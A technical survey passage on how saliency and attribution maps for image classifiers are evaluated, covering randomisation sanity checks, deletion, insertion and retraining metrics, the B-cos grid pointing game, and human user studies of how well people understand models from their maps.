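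The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Their maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomised. This fits Nie, Zhang and Patel's argument that guided backpropagation mostly recovers the input image.

In the maps from Integrated Gradients and input times gradient, the outline of a bird was still visible after several steps of randomisation. The rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when the researchers compared absolute values, but with signed values it fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

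Multiplying the gradient by the input explains both findings. Suppose four pixels have brightness (0, 0, 1, 1) and the gradient is noise, say (0.5, −1, 2, −0.3). The product is (0, 0, 2, −0.3). The first two pixels would be zero whatever the noise, so the outline of the object survives while the signs become random. Someone who sees only the absolute values could mistake the resulting map for an explanation.

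Outlines can appear even without the multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single small filter, a ReLU and a sum. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which neighbouring units are on. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform area, so the map is flat there. The pattern changes at an edge, which changes the map even if the filter is untrained.

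### What the randomisation test rewards

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that there may be a good reason for a trained network and a random one to produce similar maps. In a picture of a handwritten digit on a black background, a trained network should respond to the digit, but a random network will probably respond to it too, because there is nothing else in the picture. Both maps are then correct, and their similarity is not evidence against the method.

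They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore something that a random network would respond to. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to pictures of digits, and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. Both reached 99% accuracy. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a particular group of classes, in this case the espresso. It was right about 77% of the time. The maps from guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both looked different from the maps of a random network.

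The evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues warned against. But it is much easier to judge whether a map highlights the espresso or the baboon than whether it highlights the right parts of a bird.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more basic problem in how the test measures change. A common choice is the structural similarity index, which compares two maps patch by patch. One of its factors is

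$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the whole factor. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason why the plain gradient did so well.

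Randomising from the top also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the layers above cannot either, so a faithful map must give that pixel zero before and after randomisation. Strong signals tend to survive as well. If one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and random weights give the strong group a positive total, the weak group's total will exceed it only about 3% of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, a ResNet-34, its logits remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The map barely changed, as a faithful map should when the logits remain so similar.

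Binder and colleagues also tested the methods on the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images by replacing the 30 highest-ranked patches in each with blurred versions and tracking the fall in the class's probability. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the plain gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients. This nearly reverses the ranking from the randomisation test. They conclude that randomisation can show whether a map depends on the weights at all, but cannot rank the methods that pass.

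Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One revision averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of the picture before comparing them, so that a method gains less from being noisy. The gap between the best and worst methods shrank a little, from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Their other revision drops the comparison between maps. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

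$$q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map of the randomised network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of the map's values, which is high when the values are spread evenly over their range. By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. Every method's map changed at least somewhat when the network changed, so all the methods passed the yes-or-no version of the test, including the one Adebayo and colleagues had rejected.

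Researchers still use randomisation as a minimum requirement. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compares maps from a trained network and a fully randomised one on 100 photographs. The average correlation was 0.28, and the regions selected by the two maps overlapped by only 4% of their combined area. An edge detector would produce the same map for both networks, so the method must be doing more than detecting edges. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) also takes low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are "what the model sees". This doesn't follow, since maps of random dots would also have low similarity.

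### Deleting and inserting pixels

The most common tests of faithfulness alter the picture instead of the network. Deletion removes pixels from the highest-ranked to the lowest and plots the class's score along the way. If the map found the pixels that matter, the score falls early, so a small area under the curve is good. Insertion starts from a blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) writes the insertion score as an average:

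$$\mathrm{Ins}(\phi)=\mathbb E_{S\sim\pi_\phi}\big[s(x^S)\big]$$

In this formula, $x^S$ is the picture with the pixels in $S$ restored and the rest blurred, $s$ is the class's score, and $\pi_\phi$ picks one of the steps along the ranking given by the map $\phi$.

The two-pixel network from earlier, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a+b-2)$, outputs 3 at $a=2$ and $b=1$. If zero stands for a missing pixel, deletion gives scores of 3, 0 and 0 for a map that ranks $a$ first, with an area of 0.75. For a map that ranks $b$ first, the scores are 3, 2 and 0, and the area is 1.75. A lower area is better, so deletion correctly rates the first map higher. But the gradient, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all rank $a$ first, so they get identical scores even though their numbers differ. Deletion and insertion test only the order of the pixels, so they can't show whether a pixel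 with a map value of 4 contributed four times as much as a pixel with a map value of 1.

A bigger problem is that the altered pictures are unlike the training data. A photograph with thousands of blacked-out pixels may get a low score because the evidence is gone or because the network was never trained on anything like it. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) calls this a fundamental limitation of the approach. Blurring is less drastic than blacking out, but a blurred region can look like something else, such as fog or water.

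Some related metrics can give high scores to useless maps. Average drop, for example, keeps the parts of the picture that the map marks as important, dims the rest, and measures how much confidence the network loses. A map that marks everything as important leaves the picture unchanged, so the network loses no confidence. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* describes a deliberately absurd method called Fake-CAM that outperformed serious methods on existing metrics. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) no longer reports average drop because of such criticism. It does use deletion and insertion, but acknowledges that these are also imperfect because they feed the network inputs it has never seen.

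### Retraining on the altered pictures

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a test called remove and retrain (ROAR), which removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test picture and trains a new network from scratch on the altered pictures. Because the new network has trained on such pictures, their strangeness can no longer explain a fall in accuracy. If accuracy falls further than it does when the same number of random pixels is removed, the map did find informative pixels. The researchers repeated the training five times for each method and each share of removed pixels, so ROAR takes far more computation than the other tests.

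If accuracy doesn't fall, the result is harder to interpret, because the removed pixels may have been useless or the same information may be available elsewhere in the picture. Suppose a network identifies a bird by its beak, and the map correctly highlights the beak. A new network trained on pictures without beaks can learn to use the feet instead, so its accuracy stays high and the correct map gets a bad score. The test measures how much information about the class was in the removed pixels, but the user wanted to know whether the original network used them.

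The test also favours blurry maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) compares ordinary maps with smoothed versions of the same maps, over three datasets, nine kinds of map and three shares of removed pixels. Smoothing adds no information about the network, yet the smoothed maps did better in 76 of 81 comparisons for Gaussian blurring and 74 of 81 for a step that replaces each value with the largest one nearby. The likely reason is that a smooth map removes whole patches, while a speckled map removes scattered pixels that a new network can infer from their neighbours.

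### Planting the answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by making the pictures themselves. In *FunnyBirds* (2023), Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth used a computer to draw invented birds in 50 classes, each defined by its combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They can remove a wing and redraw the scene with the correct background behind it, so no black patch remains. They also include birds with missing parts in the training pictures, so that removing a part doesn't produce a kind of picture that is new to the network. They treat the drop in the score when each part is removed as the known answer, and check whether a map ranks the parts in the same order.

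The known answer here is the effect of a deletion. Even an exact set of contributions does not necessarily predict that effect, so a map may score low because it measures something other than the effect of deletion. The pictures are also much simpler than photographs. A method that correctly ranks five cleanly drawn parts may do worse on a bird half hidden in a bush.

Planted shortcuts, such as the watermarks that Clark and colleagues added to pictures of dogs, are closer to the faults people worry about. The researchers know that the network relies on the watermark, but not how much it contributes to any particular logit, so they know that a map should highlight it but not how strongly. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau planted an area that cannot affect the output, which gives a firmer answer because any nonzero value there is an error.

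### The grid pointing game

B-cos networks owe much of their reputation for good maps to a test that neither removes pixels nor invents objects. Böhle and colleagues chose pictures that a network classified correctly and with the most confidence, and arranged them in 500 grids of three by three, with nine different classes in each grid. They ran the network on the whole grid, made a map for each of the nine logits and computed the localisation score:

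$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{positive attribution in the correct cell}}{\text{positive attribution in the whole grid}}$$

A map that spread its values evenly would score one ninth, or 11%. The table compares the contribution maps of B-cos networks with Integrated Gradients maps for the same networks and for their ordinary counterparts.

| Network | B-cos map | Integrated Gradients, same network | Integrated Gradients, ordinary network |
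|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 85.6% | 59.2% | 21.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 90.2% | 57.5% | 26.9% |
| ResNet-50, longer training | 86.2% | 45.2% | 27.6% |
| DenseNet-161 | 93.4% | 46.3% | 24.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, longer training | 69.6% | 31.9% | 23.1% |
| ViT-B (2×2 grid) | 74.6% | 55.2% | 42.1% |
| ViT-B with four convolutional layers first (2×2 grid) | 86.5% | 57.9% | 42.0% |

On the ResNet-50, the B-cos map leads other maps of the same network by 32.7 points and those of the ordinary network by 63.3 points. Böhle and colleagues found large gaps in every architecture they tried. Longer training made the ResNet-50 more accurate but lowered its localisation score by four points.

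The rows for vision transformers (ViT) are not comparable with the others. They use a grid of four pictures, so chance is 25%. Attention lets every patch influence every other patch, so a grid disturbs a transformer at every layer. Böhle and colleagues therefore slid a window the size of one picture across the grid in half-picture steps. Four of the nine windows contain only one picture, which keeps the classes apart for much of the computation. Attention rollout still scored 25%, because it produces the same map for every class.

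The test relies on the network responding to each cell of the grid much as it would to that picture alone. Using pictures that the network classifies with high confidence makes this more plausible, but the test then gives little evidence about pictures classified wrongly or with low confidence, which people may most want explained.

The grid test also assumes that all the evidence for a class lies in that class's cell. If a grid contains a lighthouse and a ship, the sea around the ship may raise the lighthouse logit. A faithful map would show this influence and score lower for it. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge this problem. When they counted only the top 2.5% of pixels, the B-cos scores rose further, so the attribution outside the correct cell was mostly small values.

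The score ignores where attribution falls within the correct cell. A map that marked the whole lighthouse picture in red would score 100%, even if the network had used only the lamp room. A classifier that relies on snow to recognize huskies could also score very well, because the snow is in the same cell as the husky. The score therefore measures whether a map separates classes in space, but not whether it finds the right evidence for any of them.

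This helps explain why Grad-CAM also does well. In a ResNet, each picture in the grid covers a block of seven by seven cells in the last feature map, so a coarse map can score well just by highlighting the right block. Grad-CAM's main weakness, its low resolution, therefore has little effect on its score. The grid score also doesn't penalise Grad-CAM for explaining only the last part of the network, a limitation that Böhle and colleagues point out.

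### How the last layer changes the score

The comparison between B-cos and ordinary networks changes several things at once, including the loss. Gairola and colleagues varied only the loss. They trained the final layer on top of each frozen network twice, once with the usual softmax loss and once with binary cross-entropy. The table below gives the grid game scores. DINO, MoCov2 and BYOL are ways to train a network on pictures without labels, while CLIP learns from pictures and their captions.

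| Network and map | Softmax loss | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, DINO, layer-wise relevance propagation | 52% | 92% |
| Ordinary, MoCov2, layer-wise relevance propagation | 50% | 80% |
| Ordinary, BYOL, layer-wise relevance propagation | 48% | 66% |
| Ordinary, CLIP, layer-wise relevance propagation | 19% | 51% |
| B-cos, DINO, contribution map | 43% | 80% |
| B-cos, MoCov2, contribution map | 48% | 81% |
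| B-cos, BYOL, contribution map | 43% | 71% |

Changing the loss used to train one layer shifted the localisation score by 18 to 40 points, more than the choice of pre-training did. Better classification is unlikely to explain this, because the same change in vision transformers improved localisation by up to 15.7 points while accuracy changed by about one point at most and sometimes fell.

A probable difference in training loss weakens the case that B-cos units are responsible for the 63.3-point gap. The ordinary networks in that comparison were ready-made, and such networks are usually trained with a softmax loss, whereas the B-cos networks were trained with binary cross-entropy. With a softmax-trained last layer, B-cos maps scored only 43% to 48%. With binary cross-entropy, an ordinary DINO network explained by layer-wise relevance propagation scored 92%, higher than its B-cos counterpart.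 This problem does not affect the B-cos maps' 32.7-point lead over Integrated Gradients on the same B-cos network, because both maps explain the same logits.

The loss also explains only part of the results. It consistently improved Grad-CAM and input times gradient for B-cos networks, but not for ordinary ones. Gairola and colleagues also replaced the single final layer with two or three layers. When these were B-cos layers, both accuracy and localisation improved, even on top of an ordinary network. The score of Integrated Gradients on an ordinary DINO network rose from 70% to 89%. Conventional extra layers lowered the grid score on ImageNet, so the B-cos layers themselves seem to contribute to the improvement.

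The same change of loss also made the maps more compact and improved their results on a deletion test. This test removes the least important pixels first, and with a good map the prediction should stay stable for as long as possible. Comparing two attribution methods on differently trained networks therefore partly measures the difference in training.

### Comparison with experts' outlines

In medicine, experts can provide the standard for testing maps. For the CheXlocalize benchmark, radiologists outlined the signs of ten conditions on chest X-rays. *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) measured how well maps from seven methods overlapped with these outlines. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than other radiologists who marked the same X-rays. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on small signs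 and on signs with complicated shapes, and did better when the classifier was more confident.

As in the mammogram example, a map that misses the outline may correctly show that the classifier used something else, such as the drain that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. *SVD-Fusion CAM*, which uses boxes and outlines itself, acknowledges that a classifier's use of the surroundings will "penalise even a faithful explanation".

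Overlap with an outline therefore measures plausibility, and it does not separate errors of the map from errors of the classifier. The link Saporta and colleagues found between overlap and the classifier's confidence is what one would expect if some of the misses were the classifier's, although an imprecise method could also do better on clear cases. Grad-CAM's trouble with small signs looks more like a fault of the map, because its grid is too coarse to trace them. The distinction may not matter much to a hospital that wants a tool to point at the disease, but it matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to replace the map or the classifier.

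### Why the scores disagree

These tests often rank methods differently, which suggests that they don't all measure the same underlying quality. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly, and the best method on one metric was often the worst on another. Some metrics also depended heavily on undocumented settings. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* finds that insertion, deletion, remove and retrain, and a related test named ROAD also rank methods differently.

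Some of this disagreement would remain even if every test worked perfectly. Suppose a classifier gives a lighthouse score of 4 if it detects the tower or the lamp room (or both), and adds 3 if it detects the sea. The full picture scores 7. There are essentially three ways to rank the regions, because the tower and the lamp room are interchangeable:

| Order in the map | Area under deletion curve (lower is better) | Area under insertion curve (higher is better) |
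|---|---|---|
| Sea, tower, lamp room | 3.83 | 4.50 |
| Tower, sea, lamp room | 4.83 | 4.83 |
| Tower, lamp room, sea | 4.50 | 3.83 |

The order that starts with the tower and then the sea is the best by insertion and the worst by deletion. Adding the tower to an empty picture raises the score the most, but removing it from the full picture doesn't lower the score while the lamp room is still there. Deletion favors regions that are necessary for the score, while insertion favors regions that are sufficient to produce it. Users have to know which of these matters before they can use either number. In practice, the two tests also replace missing pixels differently, with insertion usually using a blurred copy of the picture and deletion using zeros.

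Other disagreements come from unreliable tests. Hedström and colleagues checked how reliable the randomisation tests are. A good test should give nearly the same result after a slight disturbance to the pictures or the weights, and a clearly different one after a severe disturbance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the revised ones between 0.53 and 0.74, but the differences were often within the margin of error. In some settings, the tests ranked Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad slightly below a map of random numbers.

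Sarpong and Commey recommend using several metrics and reporting where they conflict. *SVD-Fusion CAM* does some of this by reporting three localisation scores alongside deletion and insertion, and treating the two groups as complementary. A method that does well on all of them does not owe its results to a flaw in a single test, but its maps may still be of little help to people. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) finds that deletion, insertion and a third faithfulness score are all poor predictors of how useful maps are to people.

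## Studies that ask people to rate or read maps

Many researchers ask people about maps. The simplest questions are which map someone prefers, how clear a map is and what it highlights. People can answer these by comparing the map with the photograph, without learning anything about the classifier.

*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) describes how judging a map by how well it fits the object in a photograph can mislead. Someone who sees a map covering a beagle may conclude that the model answered "beagle" when it actually answered "grass". Another map may miss most of the dog even though the model did answer "beagle". Rating the first map high and the second low would be sensible as a judgement of fit, but both ratings would give the wrong idea of the model.

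### Choosing between maps

In *AIM*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) modified convolutional networks so that they learn, from class labels alone, which parts of their feature maps to keep. The network sets the rest to zero before it classifies the picture. In a user study, participants preferred the modified network's maps to the original's in 70.7% of cases, far more often than chance would explain.

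The two sets of maps came from different networks, so the preference is partly a judgement of the networks. One of the test datasets, Waterbirds, contains pictures of land birds and water birds whose backgrounds match the class in training but not always in testing. On the hardest group of test pictures, the original network was right 39.6% of the time and the best modified one 78.1%. A faithful map of the original network should often highlight the background, and people will tend to dislike such a map. Their preference may therefore reflect an improvement in the network, but it is not evidence that either map is faithful.

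Judging a network by where its attribution falls can also miss an improvement in accuracy. One modification raised accuracy on the hardest group to 77.1%, but the share of attribution on the bird stayed at 57.2%. On an easier version of the dataset, the same modification raised accuracy from 81.6% to 90.7%, while the share on the bird fell from 68.3% to 63.0%.

Prabhakaran and colleagues compared maps of the same classifiers. They showed 43 people a photograph with its correct label and four heatmaps, and asked them to choose one or two as the clearest and most accurate explanation. The instructions told participants to look for maps that highlighted the relevant pixels without being too broad, which favours methods that produce sharp boundaries, such as the researchers' own MorphoSHAP. MorphoSHAP was the clear favourite, but participants could judge accuracy only by how well a map fitted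 the labelled object, because they had no other information about what the classifier had used.

### Recognising what a map highlights

The same participants also did a task with right answers. They saw one heatmap beside a copy of the photograph in which only the most important area was visible. They then chose the object's class from four options or answered "not sure". The visible area was the same size for every method.

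| Method | Correctly named objects | Choices as best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% | not given |

Prabhakaran and colleagues call this task forward simulation, but they scored answers against the object in the photograph rather than the model's output. When the visible patch shows a dog's face, people can name the dog even if the classifier relied on the grass. They also included no control condition, such as a patch of the same size from the middle of the picture, so it is unclear how much the maps contributed to these high scores.

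The two-point gap between Grad-CAM and MorphoSHAP could be due to chance. Each method had about 215 to 245 trials (the paper gives a total of 976, but 43 people with 20 images each make 860), so the standard error of the difference is almost three points. MorphoSHAP's median decision time was the shortest, at 6.78 seconds, which is the paper's basis for saying it had the lowest cognitive load, but the paper's statistical test found no significant difference in decision times.

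The preference figures are harder to interpret because they add up to almost 100% without PartitionSHAP, which was one of the four maps on offer. Still, people rarely chose Grad-CAM as the best explanation, even though they recognised objects from it at least as well as from the other maps, so the map they preferred was not clearly the one they could read best.

In a larger study, people had to guess which word a map was made for. With CLIP and similar models, a researcher can request a map for "sheep" on a photograph that contains only a dog and a horse. The map often highlights one of these animals anyway. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, trace this to the way such models represent words. Each text becomes a vector of length 1, and for many methods the map depends on that vector at least approximately linearly. If $\theta$ is the angle between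 the vectors for "sheep" and "dog", then

$$V_{\text{sheep}}=\cos(\theta)\,V_{\text{dog}}+V_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $V$ is a map, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the map for the part of the "sheep" vector at right angles to "dog". The average cosine across all pairs of ImageNet class names was 0.59, so the map for "sheep" can contain much of the map for "dog" even when the image has no sheep. The researchers' method, Orthogonal Semantic Projection, removes from the word's vector whatever it shares with a list of related words and makes the map from the remainder.

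The researchers tested the projection with 200 people and 50 photographs, each containing at least two kinds of object. For each photograph, they made maps for three words using five attribution methods, with and without the projection. Participants did not know the word. They chose which of two objects in the photograph the model was focusing on, or "none of them", and rated their confidence. After learning the right answer, they rated how well the map helped them understand it. Accuracy, confidence and this last rating, which the researchers call trust, were significantly higher with the projection.

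The right answer in this task was the word the researchers had entered, which may not be what drove the model's score. Suppose the dog adds 10 to the score for "dog", and the cosine between the word vectors for "dog" and "sheep" is 0.6. The shared part of the vectors then adds 6 to the score for "sheep". A faithful map of the "sheep" score should therefore highlight the dog, unless the rest of the vector cancels this. The projection removes the highlight, which makes it easier to answer "none of them", but the new map can be less faithful to the original score because it explains the score for an altered word vector.

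Bilgiç and colleagues used insertion and deletion to check their maps against the original score. The difference between the insertion and deletion scores grew for three of the four methods they tested, for example from 3.96 to 5.08 for Grad-CAM, and hardly changed for the fourth. This suggests the projection doesn't generally damage the maps. But they don't report separate results for cases where the object is absent, which is where readability and faithfulness conflict most.

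### Drawing the same map in different ways

All these studies depend on how the researchers turned numbers into pictures. Zhao and colleagues varied the display format while keeping the maps the same. They showed Grad-CAM maps to 90 people, 30 of whom saw heatmaps, 30 contour lines and 30 masks that show only the pixels above a cutoff. For each of 60 photographs, each participant saw nine versions of one map, with different cutoffs or colour ranges, and selected those that captured the object well. The researchers chose maps that fitted the object imperfectly because they expected the display to matter little when the fit was obviously good or bad.

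People accepted more versions when the map overlapped more with the object, and this increase was almost twice as steep for heatmaps and contours as for masks. This is probably because viewers of a heatmap can discount a dim region beside the object, while a mask shows everything above the cutoff as equally important. Contours and heatmaps did not differ reliably in how many versions people accepted, but people rated contours as slightly more mentally demanding.

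Participants were also more forgiving of maps that were too large than of maps that were too small. They accepted an average of 3.59 of the nine versions when the map extended past the object, but only 2.41 when it covered just part of the object. This could give coarse methods an advantage in ratings. A map that correctly shows that a classifier used only a dog's ear may be rated lower than one that covers the whole dog and some of the carpet.

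The study used a single colour scale, from dark red to bright yellow, so it didn't test whether other colours would change people's judgements. The range of values did affect them. For heatmaps, the lowest value to receive a colour had the strongest influence on whether people accepted the map. Researchers who compare two attribution methods therefore need to draw both in the same way, or they will partly be testing how the maps are drawn. This is a particular problem for B-cos networks, whose best-known pictures are cut-outs in natural colours instead of heatmaps.

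### Ratings of B-cos concepts

*FaCT*, which breaks a B-cos network's computation into concepts and traces each one to pixels, showed people B-cos maps in a user study. Volunteers saw the ten photographs that most activated each concept and rated from 1 to 5 how interpretable and consistent the concept was. The researchers randomly chose 100 concepts from an early layer and 100 from a late layer, and presented each one both with a pixel map below every photograph and with the photographs alone. For comparison, they added 60 of the original network's channels, also with maps.

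Ten groups of volunteers split the 460 questions. Each of the 38 volunteers answered 46, and nobody saw both versions of the same concept. Volunteers rated concepts higher than channels in both layers, but the maps don't explain that difference, because the channels had maps too. The test of the maps is the comparison between concepts shown with and without them. Ratings were higher on average with the maps, and early-layer concepts gained about 0.5 points.

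The plotted comparison includes only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without maps, which probably exaggerates the gain because each version had only about four raters. Suppose a concept would average 3 over many raters, with or without a map. Four people who see only the photographs might rate it 2, 2, 3 and 3, which averages 2.5 and puts it in the comparison. Four other people, who see the maps, will probably rate it closer to 3, and the maps will seem to have helped. Concepts that by chance were rated too high without maps are less likely to be included, so these errors don't cancel out.

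This effect is called regression to the mean, and it could be large here. In an example with invented but plausible spreads for a five-point scale, the concepts' true averages are spread around 3 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and an average of four ratings typically misses the true value by 0.5. Choosing the concepts that scored 2.5 or less would then produce an apparent gain of about 0.3 points even if the maps did nothing.

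Regression to the mean doesn't easily explain why early-layer concepts gained more than late-layer ones, since the cutoff was the same for both. There is also good reason to expect a real effect, because early layers respond to simple patterns such as upward curves, and people can't tell which curves ten photographs full of different objects have in common. The curve concept gained 2.5 points and a background concept gained 3, but the researchers picked these examples for their large gains, which are probably partly luck. Reporting the difference for all 200 concepts would remove the bias from the cutoff.

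A useful map can also lower a rating. The instructions included a set of photographs that seem to share the colour black, with maps that highlight only part of the black areas. These maps should lower the rating, because they show that the obvious interpretation is wrong. The average change in rating over all concepts could therefore be small even if the maps were very informative, because useful falls would offset useful rises.

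The ratings seem to reflect how similar the highlighted parts look. The researchers scored this similarity automatically, using another network's description of the highlighted pixels. For late-layer concepts, the score's ranking agreed at least somewhat with each of the 38 volunteers' rankings, and the rank correlation was above 0.7 for 20 of them. Recognising that a concept stands for upward curves is a useful first step, but it doesn't tell a volunteer which of the network's answers depend on curves. The maps in the study explained concepts, not class decisions. The researchers didn't include gradient maps, so the results don't show whether B-cos maps are better for this purpose than the alternatives.

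### The volleyball that was a basketball

*FaCT* comes closer to explaining a decision in its example of the basketball photograph classified as volleyball. The class maps alone did not show the cause of the error. The researchers chose concepts from the twelve largest contributors to each logit. They present four concepts shared by both classes (the ball, the jerseys, the limbs and a person in a sports shirt) and two that each contributed to only one class. The photographs that most strongly activated the jersey concept included both sports.

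Shared evidence explains why both logits were high, but volleyball's logit was higher because of differences between the contributions. The researchers give each contribution as a percentage of the positive total for its own logit, so a reader can't explain the gap just by subtracting one class's percentages from the other's.

The explanation also depends on what people call the concepts. When the researchers used a program to name them, its names matched people's for "balls" and "jerseys", but it labelled the person in a sports shirt "rugby" and the limbs "flexible". The researchers analysed this case themselves and did not test whether volunteers could work out the cause of the error, or whether the concepts would help them do it.

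### An experiment that B-cos maps still need

Neither *FaCT* nor the B-cos papers by Böhle and colleagues, Arya and colleagues, and Gairola and colleagues report an experiment in which people use B-cos maps to answer questions about the model that have correct answers. Good localisation scores and readable maps are reasons to run such an experiment, but they can't replace it.

Researchers could train a B-cos network with a known fault, such as recognising huskies by the snow, and randomly assign people to four groups to study its answers. One group would see no maps, one would see contribution maps, and one would see Integrated Gradients maps of the same logits. The fourth would see maps made for other photographs, to check whether any colourful overlay changes how people behave. All the maps would use the same colours and range. Everyone would then predict the network's answers to new photographs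 without maps. If the network were wrong on half of these photographs, someone who always named the correct animal would score 50%.

Using one network for all groups would hold accuracy and training loss constant, so any difference between the groups with maps would come from the maps. Comparing B-cos maps with an ordinary network's maps would require a separate experiment, preferably with both networks trained using binary cross-entropy, because Gairola and colleagues found that the loss alone can greatly change localisation. Another group could see the natural-colour cut-outs, which would show whether any benefit comes from how the map is drawn or from its attribution values.

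B-cos maps would have the best chance of helping with a fault like reliance on the snow, because the snow is in a different part of the picture from the animal. They might help much less if the network relied on the colour of the husky's coat instead of its shape, because the map could highlight the dog in either case.

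## Experiments on predicting a model and finding its faults

Researchers have tested whether post-hoc maps help people answer questions about a network that have right answers. In some experiments, participants see how a network classifies a few pictures, with or without maps, and then predict how it will classify new ones. In others, they decide whether a network is fit for use or which of two networks is better. The researchers can score these answers because they can run the network and, in many cases, introduced its fault themselves. Nobody has yet run such an experiment on B-cos maps.

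The larger networks in these experiments follow convolutional designs from 2014 and 2015, such as VGG-16, InceptionV1 and ResNet-50. The results may not carry over to vision transformers.

### Predicting whether a network will see a cat

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a VGG-16 network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar pictures with the network's output for each. The network had correctly detected the animal in six, missed it in three, and detected an animal that wasn't there in three. Half the participants also saw a map from layer-wise relevance propagation beside each example. Nobody saw a map of the photograph they were making a prediction about, which could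 have revealed the network's output.

People with maps predicted 60.7% of the answers correctly and people without them 55.1%. The difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), and the maps didn't make people more confident.

Both groups did worse than if they had always answered "yes", which would have scored 71% because the network reported the animal, rightly or wrongly, in 10 of the 14 photographs. The examples gave participants some evidence for this rule, since the network had reported the animal in 9 of the 12. Participants instead tended to assume that the network would be right. They predicted a correct answer 67.3% of the time, but the network was right on only 42.9% of the photographs.

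Nearly all of the small average gain came from photographs the network got wrong, which is where a user most needs help. With maps, people were right about 49.2% of the network's false alarms and 43.8% of its misses. Combined with the averages for all participants, these figures imply about 45% and 30% for people without maps. Both groups scored about 79% on photographs where the network correctly found the animal. But this pattern rests on only eight photographs, and Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design doesn't support conclusions about each type of outcome. Folke and colleagues (2021) also reported, in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, that maps helped people anticipate errors. They used unedited photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

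The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed features they thought the network responded to. With maps, 83.9% of these were features with a specific location in the image, such as legs, ears or an outline, compared with 54.6% without maps. People without maps more often mentioned the background or the colour of a horse. This shift is an improvement only if the network relied on legs and outlines. If it responded to contrast or lighting, the maps could not have shown that and may have drawn attention away from the real cause.

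Maps of misses were also nearly useless because they highlighted very little. A map can't show that a cat's ears are hidden, which a person can easily say, because it can only mark what is in the picture.

### Learning that the network uses the snow

Colin and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 1,150 people, about 240 of whom were included in the analysis of each of three tasks. They divided the participants in each task into eight groups of about 30. Six groups each saw maps from a different method, and one saw no maps. The last group saw maps that marked visually conspicuous areas without using the classifier. This group shows whether an overlay helps even when it isn't based on the classifier, for example by making people look harder.

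Everyone went through three rounds. In each round, they studied five pictures with the network's answers and then predicted its answers to seven new pictures without maps. The five training pictures remained available during the test, so people didn't need to memorise them. The researchers measured the benefit of a method as a ratio:

$$\text{utility}=\frac{\text{accuracy of people who trained with the maps}}{\text{accuracy of people who trained without maps}}$$

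A utility of 1 means that the maps made no difference. The table gives the average over the three rounds, with an asterisk where the difference from the group without maps was statistically significant.

| Maps during training | Husky or wolf | Two leaf families | Two fox species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Input times gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
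| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Conspicuous areas only | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

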